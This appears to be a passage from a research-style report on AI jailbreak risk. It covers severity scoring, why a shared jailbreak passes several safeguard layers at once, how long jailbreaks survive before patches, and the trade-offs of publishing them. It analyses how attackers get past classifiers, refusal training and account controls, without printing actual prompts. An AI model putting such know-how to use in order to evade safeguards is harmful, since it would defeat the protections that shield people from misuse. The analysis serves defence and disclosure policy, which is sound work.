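A rival score does count transfer. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four fractions: the share of AI companies affected (BV), the share of models affected (BM), the share of subjects to which someone can redirect the jailbreak (RT), and the quality of the answers (FD). The formula is:

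10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95, but would score 5.05 if it affected only one company and one model, so wider transfer raises the score only moderately. The formula has no term for publication, so releasing the jailbreak would not change its score.

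### Why a severity score isn't a probability

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that security teams need a standard measure of severity to prioritize problems they can never fully solve. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) provides one for ordinary software flaws. A separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular software flaw in the next 30 days. Neither of the jailbreak schemes includes an equivalent forecast.

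A risk analyst can't simply convert a jailbreak's scores into expected attacks or financial losses. The axis scores are ranks, so a 2 for ease of deployment doesn't mean that twice as many people can use the jailbreak as one that scores 1. Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below, but seriousness has no unit here. The Forum groups ease of deployment and ease of discovery under "likelihood", but neither axis includes how many people want to carry out an attack or how long they have before a patch.

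These omissions can matter more than the score. Suppose two published jailbreaks for different models both score 10, with the same marks on every axis. Each attacker who uses either one has a 0.2% chance of causing serious damage before the developer patches it. Five attackers use the first, perhaps because few people have access to that model, and 500 use the second. If the attackers succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one causes serious damage is about 1% for the first jailbreak and 63% for the second.

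## Why can one shared jailbreak get past several safeguards at once?

Having several safeguard layers helps when an attempt that gets past one can still fail at the next. A shared jailbreak can usually get past all of them because its finder has already tested it on the complete product. On a public chatbot, that means testing it against the input classifier, the refusal training and the output classifier together. If any one of them stops the jailbreak, the finder gets no useful answer and has nothing worth posting.

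### Only the successes circulate

The invented chatbot has three layers that each miss 10% of attempts, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If each of those 1,000 attempts uses a different method, the inventors of the 999 failures drop them, and the inventor of the one success posts it. A newcomer who makes up a method still has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but one who copies the post has a method that has already passed all three layers and will pass them again if the same input always produces the same result.

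This is a selection effect. The figure of 1 in 1,000 describes all attempts, but the later user draws only from the successes. The later user's chance is

P(passes every layer | someone shared it)

which can be close to 1 even when the chance for an average attempt is 0.001.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews research on backup programs for safety-critical systems. It explains that software failures are systematic, meaning that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Anyone who knows the input can therefore reproduce the failure.

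The selection argument is a piece of reasoning about what people share, not an experimental result, and several things can weaken it.

### When a copied jailbreak does worse

Language models are less repeatable than most software. If every prompt had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of success, copying one that worked wouldn't help, so the argument requires success to depend at least partly on the method. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reran 700 attack prompts on a small open-weight model, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals even though the model was set to choose the most likely next word every time. Commercial chatbots often add randomness, so they probably vary more. A copied prompt will tend to work less reliably than its finder's success suggests, but still far more often than an untested one.

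Some posted jailbreaks never worked. If nine people post false claims alongside one real success, a newcomer who picks a post at random has a 10% chance of getting the real one. That is still 100 times the chance of inventing a working method. The newcomer could also try all ten, at a greater risk of being caught.

Safeguards can also change after the finder tests the jailbreak. Suppose the developer, unaware of the jailbreak, replaces the output classifier with one that misses 10% of attempts. The jailbreak wasn't tested against the new classifier, so its success rate falls from 100% to about 10%. A patch aimed at the jailbreak itself could reduce that rate to zero. The success rate can also drop if the finder tested the jailbreak on a version of the product with fewer layers than the later user's version.

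Finally, the jailbreak may not be universal. It might work on only 40% of later users' requests, for example.

These reductions multiply if they are unrelated. If one in ten posts contains a real jailbreak, the jailbreak covers 40% of requests, and one new layer misses 10%, a copied method works 0.4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1). That is low, but still four times the success rate of an average attempt.

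### How a 5% share raises success 51-fold

A few attackers with a working jailbreak can dominate the total. Suppose that 5% of attempts on the invented chatbot use a shared jailbreak that passes all three layers, and that the other 95% face the layers independently as before. The overall success rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

or about 5.1%. This is 51 times the independent estimate of 0.1%. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on how far the jailbreak had spread and whether the developer had patched it.

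Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 use the shared jailbreak and 950 don't. They move through the layers like this:

| Layer | Shared-jailbreak attempts let through | Other attempts let through | Share of arriving attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 50 | 95 | 14.5% |
| Refusal training | 50 | 9.5 | 41% |
| Output classifier | 50 | 0.95 | 86% |

The output classifier still stops 90% of ordinary attempts. It looks much less effective than that because the earlier layers have removed nearly everything else, so most of what reaches it is the shared jailbreak.

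Even with current data, an analyst could greatly underestimate how many attempts get past all three layers. If each layer is tested separately on all 1,000 attempts, each misses 14.5%. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.3%, which is too low by a factor of 17. The separate rates are correct, but they don't show whether the same attempts beat every layer.

Better layers of the same kind barely help. If each layer missed 1% of ordinary attempts instead of 10%, the overall success rate would fall only from 5.1% to 5.0%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the extreme case, though it is about making AI systems safe rather than stopping their misuse. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10%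 of the time, so they work no better than one.

Risk analysts would call the release of such a jailbreak a common-cause event, meaning one that makes several supposedly separate protections fail together. Reliability engineers have standard ways to correct for these events, such as the beta-factor method.

### A fourth layer that the prompt doesn't touch

Someone who copies a jailbreak prompt can use it to get past the safeguards that respond to text, but the prompt doesn't give them a verified identity or an account in good standing. Identity checks and account bans can therefore stop people whose prompts would get past all the other safeguards.

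How much a fourth layer helps the invented chatbot depends almost entirely on whether the shared jailbreak also passes it. Each of the layers added below stops 90% of the attempts that don't have a way around it:

| Fourth layer | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Another filter, which the jailbreak also passes | 5.0% |
| An identity check, which the jailbreak doesn't affect | 0.51% |
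| The same identity check, but a fifth of the people with the jailbreak also buy verified accounts | 1.4% |

The identity check cuts success by a factor of ten, for both the shared jailbreak and ordinary attempts. But multiplying all four miss rates gives a success rate of 0.01%, while the real figure is 0.51%, again 51 times higher, because the other three layers still fail together.

The last row describes a realistic worry. Trim's tutorial and paid jailbreak services both offer attackers ways around the account controls as well as the text filters. Once people trade both kinds of workaround together, the fourth layer is no longer separate from the others.

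Unlike filters, identity checks screen people rather than individual requests. If one attacker in ten gets through the check, that person can then make hundreds of requests. Account bans can come too late. If a ban comes a day after a successful jailbreak, it blocks further requests, but the attacker still has the answer. The delay matters less for a crime that needs a long series of answers than for one that needs a single script.

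### Why layers fail together even without sharing

Safeguards' failures can be correlated even if nobody shares anything. Engineers met this problem decades ago when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would rarely fail on the same inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) credits Eckhardt and Lee (1985) with showing that independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

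The reason is that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Applied to an invented pair of safeguards, half of all harmful requests might be easy to disguise, so that each safeguard misses 19% of them. Each safeguard misses only 1% of the other half. The average miss rate is 10%, so an analyst who assumed independence would expect both to miss 1% of requests. They actually miss

(0.19² + 0.01²) / 2 = 0.0181

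or 1.8%, even though they fail independently on any given request. In general, the chance that two such layers both fail is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance in difficulty across requests. If every request were equally difficult, the variance would be zero and simple multiplication would work.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so using different methods makes joint failures less common. In theory, the versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the second safeguard has the opposite weaknesses, missing 1% of the requests on which the first misses 19%, and 19% of those on which the first misses 1%. Both safeguards then miss the same request only 0.19% of the time (0.19 × 0.01), about a fifth of the independent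 estimate.

In examples like these, varying difficulty usually raises the attack success rate much less than sharing does. If the same half of requests is harder for all three layers to catch, 0.34% of attempts succeed, compared with 0.1% if the layers fail independently and 5.1% when 5% of attempts use the shared jailbreak. The two causes also call for different remedies, because building safeguards that work in different ways can help with varying difficulty but doesn't stop a jailbreak that has already beaten all of them.

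### Measurements on jailbreak defences

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this dependence in a study first released in August 2026 and revised in November. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open-weight model with weak refusal training. The safeguards included filters for statistically unusual text, detectors that monitor the model's internal signals, and a separate AI classifier called a guard model. They then used an automated search to attack each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, and repeated the whole process three times.

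Their main measure is a correlation, which is 0 if two safeguards' failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same requests. In the invented example with the shared jailbreak, any two safeguards have a correlation of 0.31, so a fairly modest correlation can accompany a very large error in the estimated risk.

The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguards, the results had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. None of the pairs had a correlation clearly above that baseline, so these figures aren't strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

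Most of the association came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. The researchers measured this by each request's success rate against the unprotected model. Controlling for it reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the correlation. That share varied with the model and the attack. It was only 34% on Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, and 48% with a different automated attack on Vicuna.

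Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compares his results with earlier correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for 15 pairs in a seven-layer system. Those correlations come from the August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, so they don't independently confirm the November results. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version had a flaw that could make the attacks on two safeguards repeat the same search, which may have affected the older correlations.

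The researchers also attacked the safeguards as a complete system. Apart from the guard model, each of the six safeguards let through between 65% and 75% of attacks when tested alone. Multiplying the six rates predicts that about 14% of attacks would beat all six together, but 57% did. A more careful prediction, which counted only the requests that had beaten every safeguard separately, was still too low at 47%. The same kind of prediction was also too low on Llama 2 (1.3%, compared with an actual 6.3%).

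The guard model alone cut attack success to 3%, and adding it to the Vicuna system cut success to about 2%, so the seven layers together blocked little more than the guard model did alone. The complete system also refused 83% of the harmless prompts in a matched test set, compared with 8% for Vicuna without safeguards.

Even the guard model's result depended on the attacker. When the researchers switched to an AI attacker that rewrote its own prompts, the share of attacks that got past the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, although this attacker made only a thirtieth as many tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that traditional reliability models assume a fixed mix of inputs, but here an opponent chooses them. Sharing can change the mix quickly, so a safeguard that misses 3% of attacks on Monday might miss a much larger share by Friday because more attackers have learned which method to use.

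The search made new prompts for each safeguard, so these correlations show whether two safeguards tend to fail on the same harmful requests. They don't show how often a prompt that has gotten past a complete system works for the next person who tries it.

The study's closest equivalent to a copied jailbreak is a piece of text that the researchers added unchanged to all 100 requests. It succeeded on 32% of attempts against Vicuna without safeguards. One of the text filters stopped it every time, while another never did. The text had not been selected for beating these safeguards, and the result fits the selection argument's main condition, that a copied method is reliable only against safeguards it has already been tested on.

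### Does a different kind of layer help?

Yang tested this on five safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting files or sending data, before the agent carries it out. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. He tested them on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that the safeguards should have blocked them.

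Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they actually both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%. Combined with one of these judges, they missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

To compare such combinations, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate, using the geometric mean of the actual layers' miss rates. For layers with equal miss rates, the formula is

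ln(joint miss rate) / ln(miss rate of one layer)

Two AI judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, depending on the pair and on whether referring an action to a human counted as catching it. The rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. The same formula gives only about 1.5 for the three layers in the invented example when 5% of attempts use the shared jailbreak.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from DeepSeek failed on many of the same actions as the others. A company that buys a second AI filter from another supplier may therefore get less extra protection than it expects.

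A layer's accuracy alone was also a poor guide to its value. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals counted as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught the same actions.

Yang detected no clear correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but he could not establish statistically that they were independent. On a separate collection of risky commands from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. The original rules also missed 53% of actions involving cloud systems and similar subjects, so they would be of little use there even if they failed independently of the other layers.

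Nobody in Yang's study was trying to beat the safeguards, which is the biggest difference from a shared jailbreak. He warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. If that attacker also found wording that got past the judge and posted it, later users would have a way past both layers, even if the two had rarely failed together in testing. The study doesn't cover identity checks or account bans, but knowing how these work is less useful to an attacker than knowing the rules. Someone who has read how an identity check works still needs a document that passes it.

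## How long does a shared jailbreak keep working?

A jailbreak that gets past every safeguard layer keeps doing so until the developer changes one of them. The exposure window runs from when someone first shares a jailbreak to when a patch stops it. A patch can change the model, its classifiers or the rules on who may use it.

An invented jailbreak might go through these stages:

| Day | What happens | Original wording works | A shared version works |
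|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder discovers it and uses it alone | Yes | No |
| 30 | The finder posts it on a forum | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | The developer notices it | Yes | Yes |
| 37 | A classifier update blocks that wording | No | No |
| 40 | Another user posts a reworded version | No | Yes |
| 45 | A broader update blocks the rewording and its close relatives | No | No |

The original wording has an exposure window of seven days, but forum members have a working jailbreak for 12 of the 15 days after the first post. The window excludes the month of private use, even though the finder could do harm throughout that month.

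### Noticing the jailbreak

Most of a jailbreak's lifespan can pass before anyone starts working on a patch. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail that classifies both the inputs and outputs of customers' AI models. Its staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal testers, recent research papers and security forums, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak that a seller keeps on a private server might not reach any of these sources for a long time.

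Automation speeds up the search for new jailbreaks but still leaves a delay. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that looks for new jailbreak datasets and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and updates itself without human help. If jailbreaks are published at random times, a monthly schedule adds an average of about 15 days to the time a jailbreak keeps working, compared with three or four days for a weekly one. The system also uses popularity to choose datasets, so it will tend to miss jailbreaks that few people have seen.

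Reporting a jailbreak directly to the developer may not prompt work on a fix. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model's answers, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback, which offered no acknowledgement and no way to describe the method. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

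### Four kinds of patch

**Classifier updates** are usually the quickest way to stop a particular jailbreak while keeping the model available. The classifier is a separate and often much smaller system, so the developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Sangfor's automated process takes about 16 hours. Staff spend two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples. AI systems then spend about five hours writing training data and three checking it, and training takes another six. Some updates need a further round of training and take 24 hours in total.

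**Retraining the model** can make it refuse the jailbreak even when a classifier misses the request, but retraining is slow and expensive. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) says that the safety training in deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

**Account action** can take effect as soon as the developer identifies an account, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else who has it. Restricting a model to people with verified identities also shuts out attackers the developer hasn't noticed.

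**Withdrawing access** to a model immediately stops every jailbreak, but it also shuts out every legitimate user. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch. The US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the model for every customer.

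Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it announced on 30 June, and restored access the next day. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive when first released.

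The classifier took at most the 18 days between the order and the announcement, and may have taken less, since Anthropic also spent that time reviewing the evidence with the government. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a US think tank, says the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so the delay before the order may reflect a disagreement about severity more than technical difficulty.

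### Models that people can download

All four kinds of patch depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't retrain that copy, put a classifier in front of it or close the user's account. The developer can release a safer version, but attackers have no reason to switch to it.

A jailbreak for a downloaded model can keep working indefinitely. A company that hosts the same model for customers can add its own filters, but these protect only its own service. Attackers may stop needing the jailbreak when newer tools do the same job better, or when they remove the model's refusals altogether. A risk analyst should assume that the jailbreak will keep working for as long as the model is useful to attackers.

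A jailbreak can also keep working on models that stay on the developer's servers, if the developer patches its newest model but still offers an older one without the fix.

### What JailbreaksOverTime measured

JailbreaksOverTime is a dataset for testing how well detectors keep up as jailbreaks change. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. All the jailbreaks are meant to be universal and to work in a single message.

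About 3,000 of them come from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, which gave them vote counts for 76 prompts over ten months. Visitors could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could in principle lose support.

The researchers used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day. They drew ten prompts a day by imagining novices, who picked from the prompts with the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and experienced users, who picked from those gaining votes fastest. They then paired each prompt with a different harmful request. The remaining 900 or so jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. The researchers relabelled that collection and discarded most of its prompts, often because they served only one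 purpose.

These votes don't measure exposure windows. If a prompt has 500 net votes when OpenAI patches it and 20 visitors then vote it down, it still has 480 and stays near the top of the page. Most people who once found it useful have no reason to come back and change their vote. Piet and colleagues also treated the day a prompt received the most votes as the day it appeared and ignored earlier votes, so the dataset leaves out its early circulation.

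The dataset is much better at showing how quickly a detector goes out of date. The researchers trained one on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Regular retraining recovered nearly all of this loss. At a threshold where the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, a version that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and a version retrained every week caught 99.7%. Retraining worked just as well with the detector's own earlier judgments as labels as it did with correct human labels. In the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

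This success depended on the initial human-labelled data. When the detector started with only one week of it, retraining every two months on the detector's own labels brought no improvement. The detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks with or without retraining, and the researchers had to accept a false alarm rate of 0.3% in this test.

The decay is slow partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. They drew about 3,000 samples from 76 prompts, so each prompt appears about 40 times on average, with different requests attached. The prompt writers were also trying to beat ChatGPT rather than this detector. Attackers who kept running into the detector would probably change their methods faster.

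Piet and colleagues tested the regularly retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in the data. Among those that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of one kind and 10% of the other.

A second system, which the researchers call active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. After a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the model answers requests for several different kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. The system can identify a new method, but only after someone has used it successfully.

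### Blocking a family from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a developer could learn from a single successful jailbreak. They gave each defence one example of each of six published attack strategies, then tested it on new attacks using the same strategies and on unseen variants.

The best defence used another AI model to write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and trained an input classifier on them. On average across three models, this cut the success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. It refused only slightly more harmless requests. Going from no imitations to the largest number tested cut the success rate across both sets from 12% to about 1.3%.

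Another defence used text-matching rules, which can be written quickly. After one example, these were also very effective against the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants. Attackers can quickly get around a rule that recognises a jailbreak's wording.

Even a 15-fold reduction may not stop a persistent attacker. Suppose a variant worked half the time before the update. It now works about 3.3% of the time, so 20 independent attempts still give roughly a 49% chance of at least one success. If the original strategy also worked half the time, its 240-fold reduction leaves about a 4% chance over the same number of attempts.

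The study was a simulation, and it measured how many examples a defence needed, not how many hours it took to deploy. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design new strategies around it. They also think fast patching should not be the only protection where a single answer could cause great harm, because the patch comes only after the model has given that answer.

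### From a benchmark to a product

Later systems have tried to find the examples themselves. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that flags unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. Its developers report that it adapted to new attacks in fewer update steps than LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, which needed between four and 44. Ming and colleagues later tested AdaptiveGuard and found that it did fairly well on new jailbreak techniques, but its detector never reacted to two new categories of harmful content because those prompts looked like ordinary text.

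Sangfor's system, in commercial use since April 2026, provides the best public timings. In two months, Sangfor's staff identified 15 new threats, some jailbreak techniques and others new kinds of harmful content. The system closed 14 without further human help. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours of work per threat, compared with 16 to 24 for the automated one. Including the time to find and assess the threat, the manual process took from a few days to a couple of weeks. The 16 to 24 hours can't be compared directly with that longer figure because they leave out the time before staff suspect a threat. Ming and colleagues also say that release review now partly determines how long the process takes, but their breakdown of the hours doesn't include it.

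The updates seem to have taught the guardrail to recognise more than the wording of the examples. For each of three jailbreak techniques, the researchers tested it on a similar attack from the academic literature that it hadn't trained on. On a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, the original guardrail scored between 71 and 82, and the final version between 92 and 97.

Fast updates didn't necessarily cause more false alarms. The original guardrail wrongly blocked 67% of harmless prompts written in the style of one jailbreak. An update that included many harmless examples in that style reduced this to under 2%. Sangfor also holds back any update that lowers the score on an older threat by more than five points, so that fixing one jailbreak doesn't make an older one work again.

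The researchers, several of whom work for Sangfor, selected six of the 15 threats and published results for those. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the results provide no evidence about jailbreaks that take a long conversation.

### Are quick fixes realistic?

Google doesn't think a disclosure programme is the right way to deal with jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company as saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

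The two sides may be talking about different repairs. Google's description fits the general weakness of refusal training and filters, which nobody has shown how to fix quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are talking about known classes of jailbreak, and the evidence on those supports them. Peng and colleagues blocked most variants after seeing one example, and Sangfor's guardrail needed about 30 examples and a day's work.

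Some known jailbreaks may be hard to patch. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit "a fundamental capability" and will take a long time to patch. Sangfor's one failure, a threat that the usual method couldn't fix, is a small example. Developers may also be reluctant to release a quick classifier update if it blocks too many legitimate requests.

Old jailbreaks sometimes survive because developers don't prioritise fixing them. Landymore reports in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that researchers at Ben-Gurion University found a technique more than seven months old that still worked on many leading models. The article is undated but comes from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. When the researchers contacted the developers, some didn't reply and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, so the technique's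 survival for seven months is poor evidence that it was hard to fix.

Published repair times would settle much of this dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the public still cannot see how quickly developers respond, and they want an independent body to publish the average time to fix for each model. Until then, the Fable 5 case and Sangfor's figures are useful examples, but neither shows how long a typical jailbreak lasts on a major chatbot.

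### The prompt and the method behind it

A jailbreak method can keep working after a developer blocks the exact prompt that used it. FAR.AI's testers expected this, so they rebuilt published jailbreaks instead of pasting them. Attackers can also build on a jailbreak that only partly works. Anthropic describes how government testers built an automated system that refined a less effective jailbreak into a universal one.

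Risk models generally need to account for how long the method works, because attackers care whether any version of the prompt still works. In the invented timeline, an analyst who tracked only the original wording would count seven days of exposure. People who copied whatever the forum offered had a working version for 12 days, and someone who could reword the prompt without help might have had one for all 15.

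The right figure therefore depends on the attackers' skill. For novices who can only paste prompts, the analyst needs to know how soon after each patch someone else posts a replacement. Only a patch that covers the whole family of jailbreaks stops skilled attackers, and only until they find a different method.

The length of the window also depends on how broadly the analyst defines "method." If any request for a model to play a role counts as the same method, then that method has worked on one model or another since the first chatbots, and its window never closes. A more useful definition groups versions that an attacker can easily turn into one another. If getting past a patch takes as much work as finding a new jailbreak, the analyst should treat the result as a new jailbreak with its own window.

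Existing figures give only rough limits on how long methods last under this definition. Shen and colleagues found that the larger families of similar prompts circulated for an average of 208 days, but people can go on posting a jailbreak after it stops working. The Ben-Gurion test shows that a technique could keep working for at least seven months on models whose developers had done little to stop it, but not when the technique failed.

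## Does publishing a jailbreak raise or lower the risk?

A developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Publishing one gets the developer's attention, but it also gives the method to attackers who could not have found it themselves. Whether publishing raises or lowers the risk depends on the jailbreak.

People who find a jailbreak can tell only the developer, or tell nobody, instead of publishing it immediately. They can also follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed delay.

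### What publication does

The argument against publishing is that copying a jailbreak is much easier than finding one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more openness from AI companies, but even they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because criminals could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer reacts.

Supporters of publication point out that a developer may ignore a private report, or fix its own model and leave other companies unaware that their own models have the same weakness. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), many researchers report a flaw to just one developer or don't report it at all. A public post can reach every affected company at once and puts pressure on all of them to act. It also gives customers and governments some idea of how well the safeguards work.

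Published jailbreaks also help people who build defences. Peng and colleagues used published attack strategies to test fast patching, and FAR.AI took most of the building blocks for its tests from public sources, which attackers can also read.

### Comparing the options

Whether publishing a jailbreak raises or lowers the risk depends mostly on how many attackers already have it, how quickly the developer patches it, and how much detail the finder releases.

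Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imaginary model has 1,000 would-be attackers. A jailbreak that the developer never hears about works for another 200 days, while one that it hears about works for another 10. Publishing the full method brings the number of attackers who have it to 300 immediately. Multiplying attackers by days gives a rough measure of exposure, in attacker-days:

| What the finder does | 10 attackers already have it | 200 attackers already have it |
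|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Reports it privately | 100 | 2,000 |
| Publishes it in full | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If few attackers have a jailbreak, publishing it is worse than saying nothing, and a private report is far better than either. If many already have it, publishing is much better than saying nothing and only somewhat worse than a private report.

These figures assume that developers act on every private report. If they ignore one in ten, the average exposure after a private report rises to 290 attacker-days for the little-known jailbreak and 5,800 for the widely held one. Publishing is then the better choice for the widely held jailbreak. Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep developers from ignoring reports, because the prospect of publication gives them a reason to act.

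The finder can also choose how much to reveal. A developer needs the full prompt to reproduce the problem, but the public doesn't. Announcing that a jailbreak exists directly helps almost no attackers, and a general description mainly helps people skilled enough to rebuild the method. If attackers have already downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't patch their copies, so publishing the full method lets more people attack without shortening the time those copies stay vulnerable.

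### Evidence from software flaws

These quantities are hard to measure for jailbreaks, but researchers have measured similar ones for software flaws. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. They searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

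The abstract, posted on the Full Disclosure mailing list, reports that the volume of attacks on a flaw rose by up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. This supports the worry that publication gives the method to people who didn't have it. But zero-day attacks had already lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, so the lack of publicity had not protected the victims.

The 100,000-fold rise is a maximum, not a typical value. It also measures attacks rather than damage, and an attack fails if the computer's owner has installed the patch. Since attackers had already found all 18 flaws, the study can't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that no attacker knew about. *From exclusive to widespread*, a 2026 conference abstract by Zettl-Schabath and Roy, describes a similar pattern in which opportunistic attackers quickly start exploiting a flaw once it is public.

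Attackers are more likely to have a flaw already if different people often find the same ones. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 flaws from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent finders within a year.

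The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw, which may explain much of the gap. RAND's flaws came from professionals who wanted ones that would stay secret, while the other study covered popular programs that many people were searching. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both estimates may be too low.

Even at the higher figure, a short delay seems to add little risk. If the chance of rediscovery is 20% a year and spread evenly, the chance that someone else finds the flaw is about 0.6% during a ten-day fix and 36% over two years without a fix.

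### Where the comparison fails

Publishing a jailbreak should, in one respect, do less harm than publishing a software flaw. When a company patches a model on its own servers, it protects that whole service at once. Software users usually have to install updates, and those who are slow to update remain targets long after disclosure.

Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A software patch usually corrects the faulty code, but a classifier update may block one version of a jailbreak and leave related ones working. People who learned the method from a post can keep adapting it.

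Public warnings also help more with software flaws than with jailbreaks. In its draft severity framework, Anthropic repeats the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Thousands of organisations may run a flawed program, and all of them need to know. By contrast, the people who can fix a jailbreak are mostly the developers of the affected models. Seeing the prompt doesn't help potential victims, such as the targets of phishing emails, protect themselves. If a private report reaches every affected developer and they all act on it, publishing the prompt adds little protection.

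Rediscovery rates for software flaws don't carry over well to jailbreaks either. Two people who report the same software flaw have usually found the same mistake in the code, but it is much less clear when two jailbreaks are the same. The rate must also vary greatly between models. FAR.AI's random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 about once in every 16 attempts, so a determined attacker hardly needs someone else to publish one. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5. A published universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would give attackers something they would struggle to get any other way, so publication is probably most dangerous for the best-protected models.

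### Where to report a jailbreak in 2026

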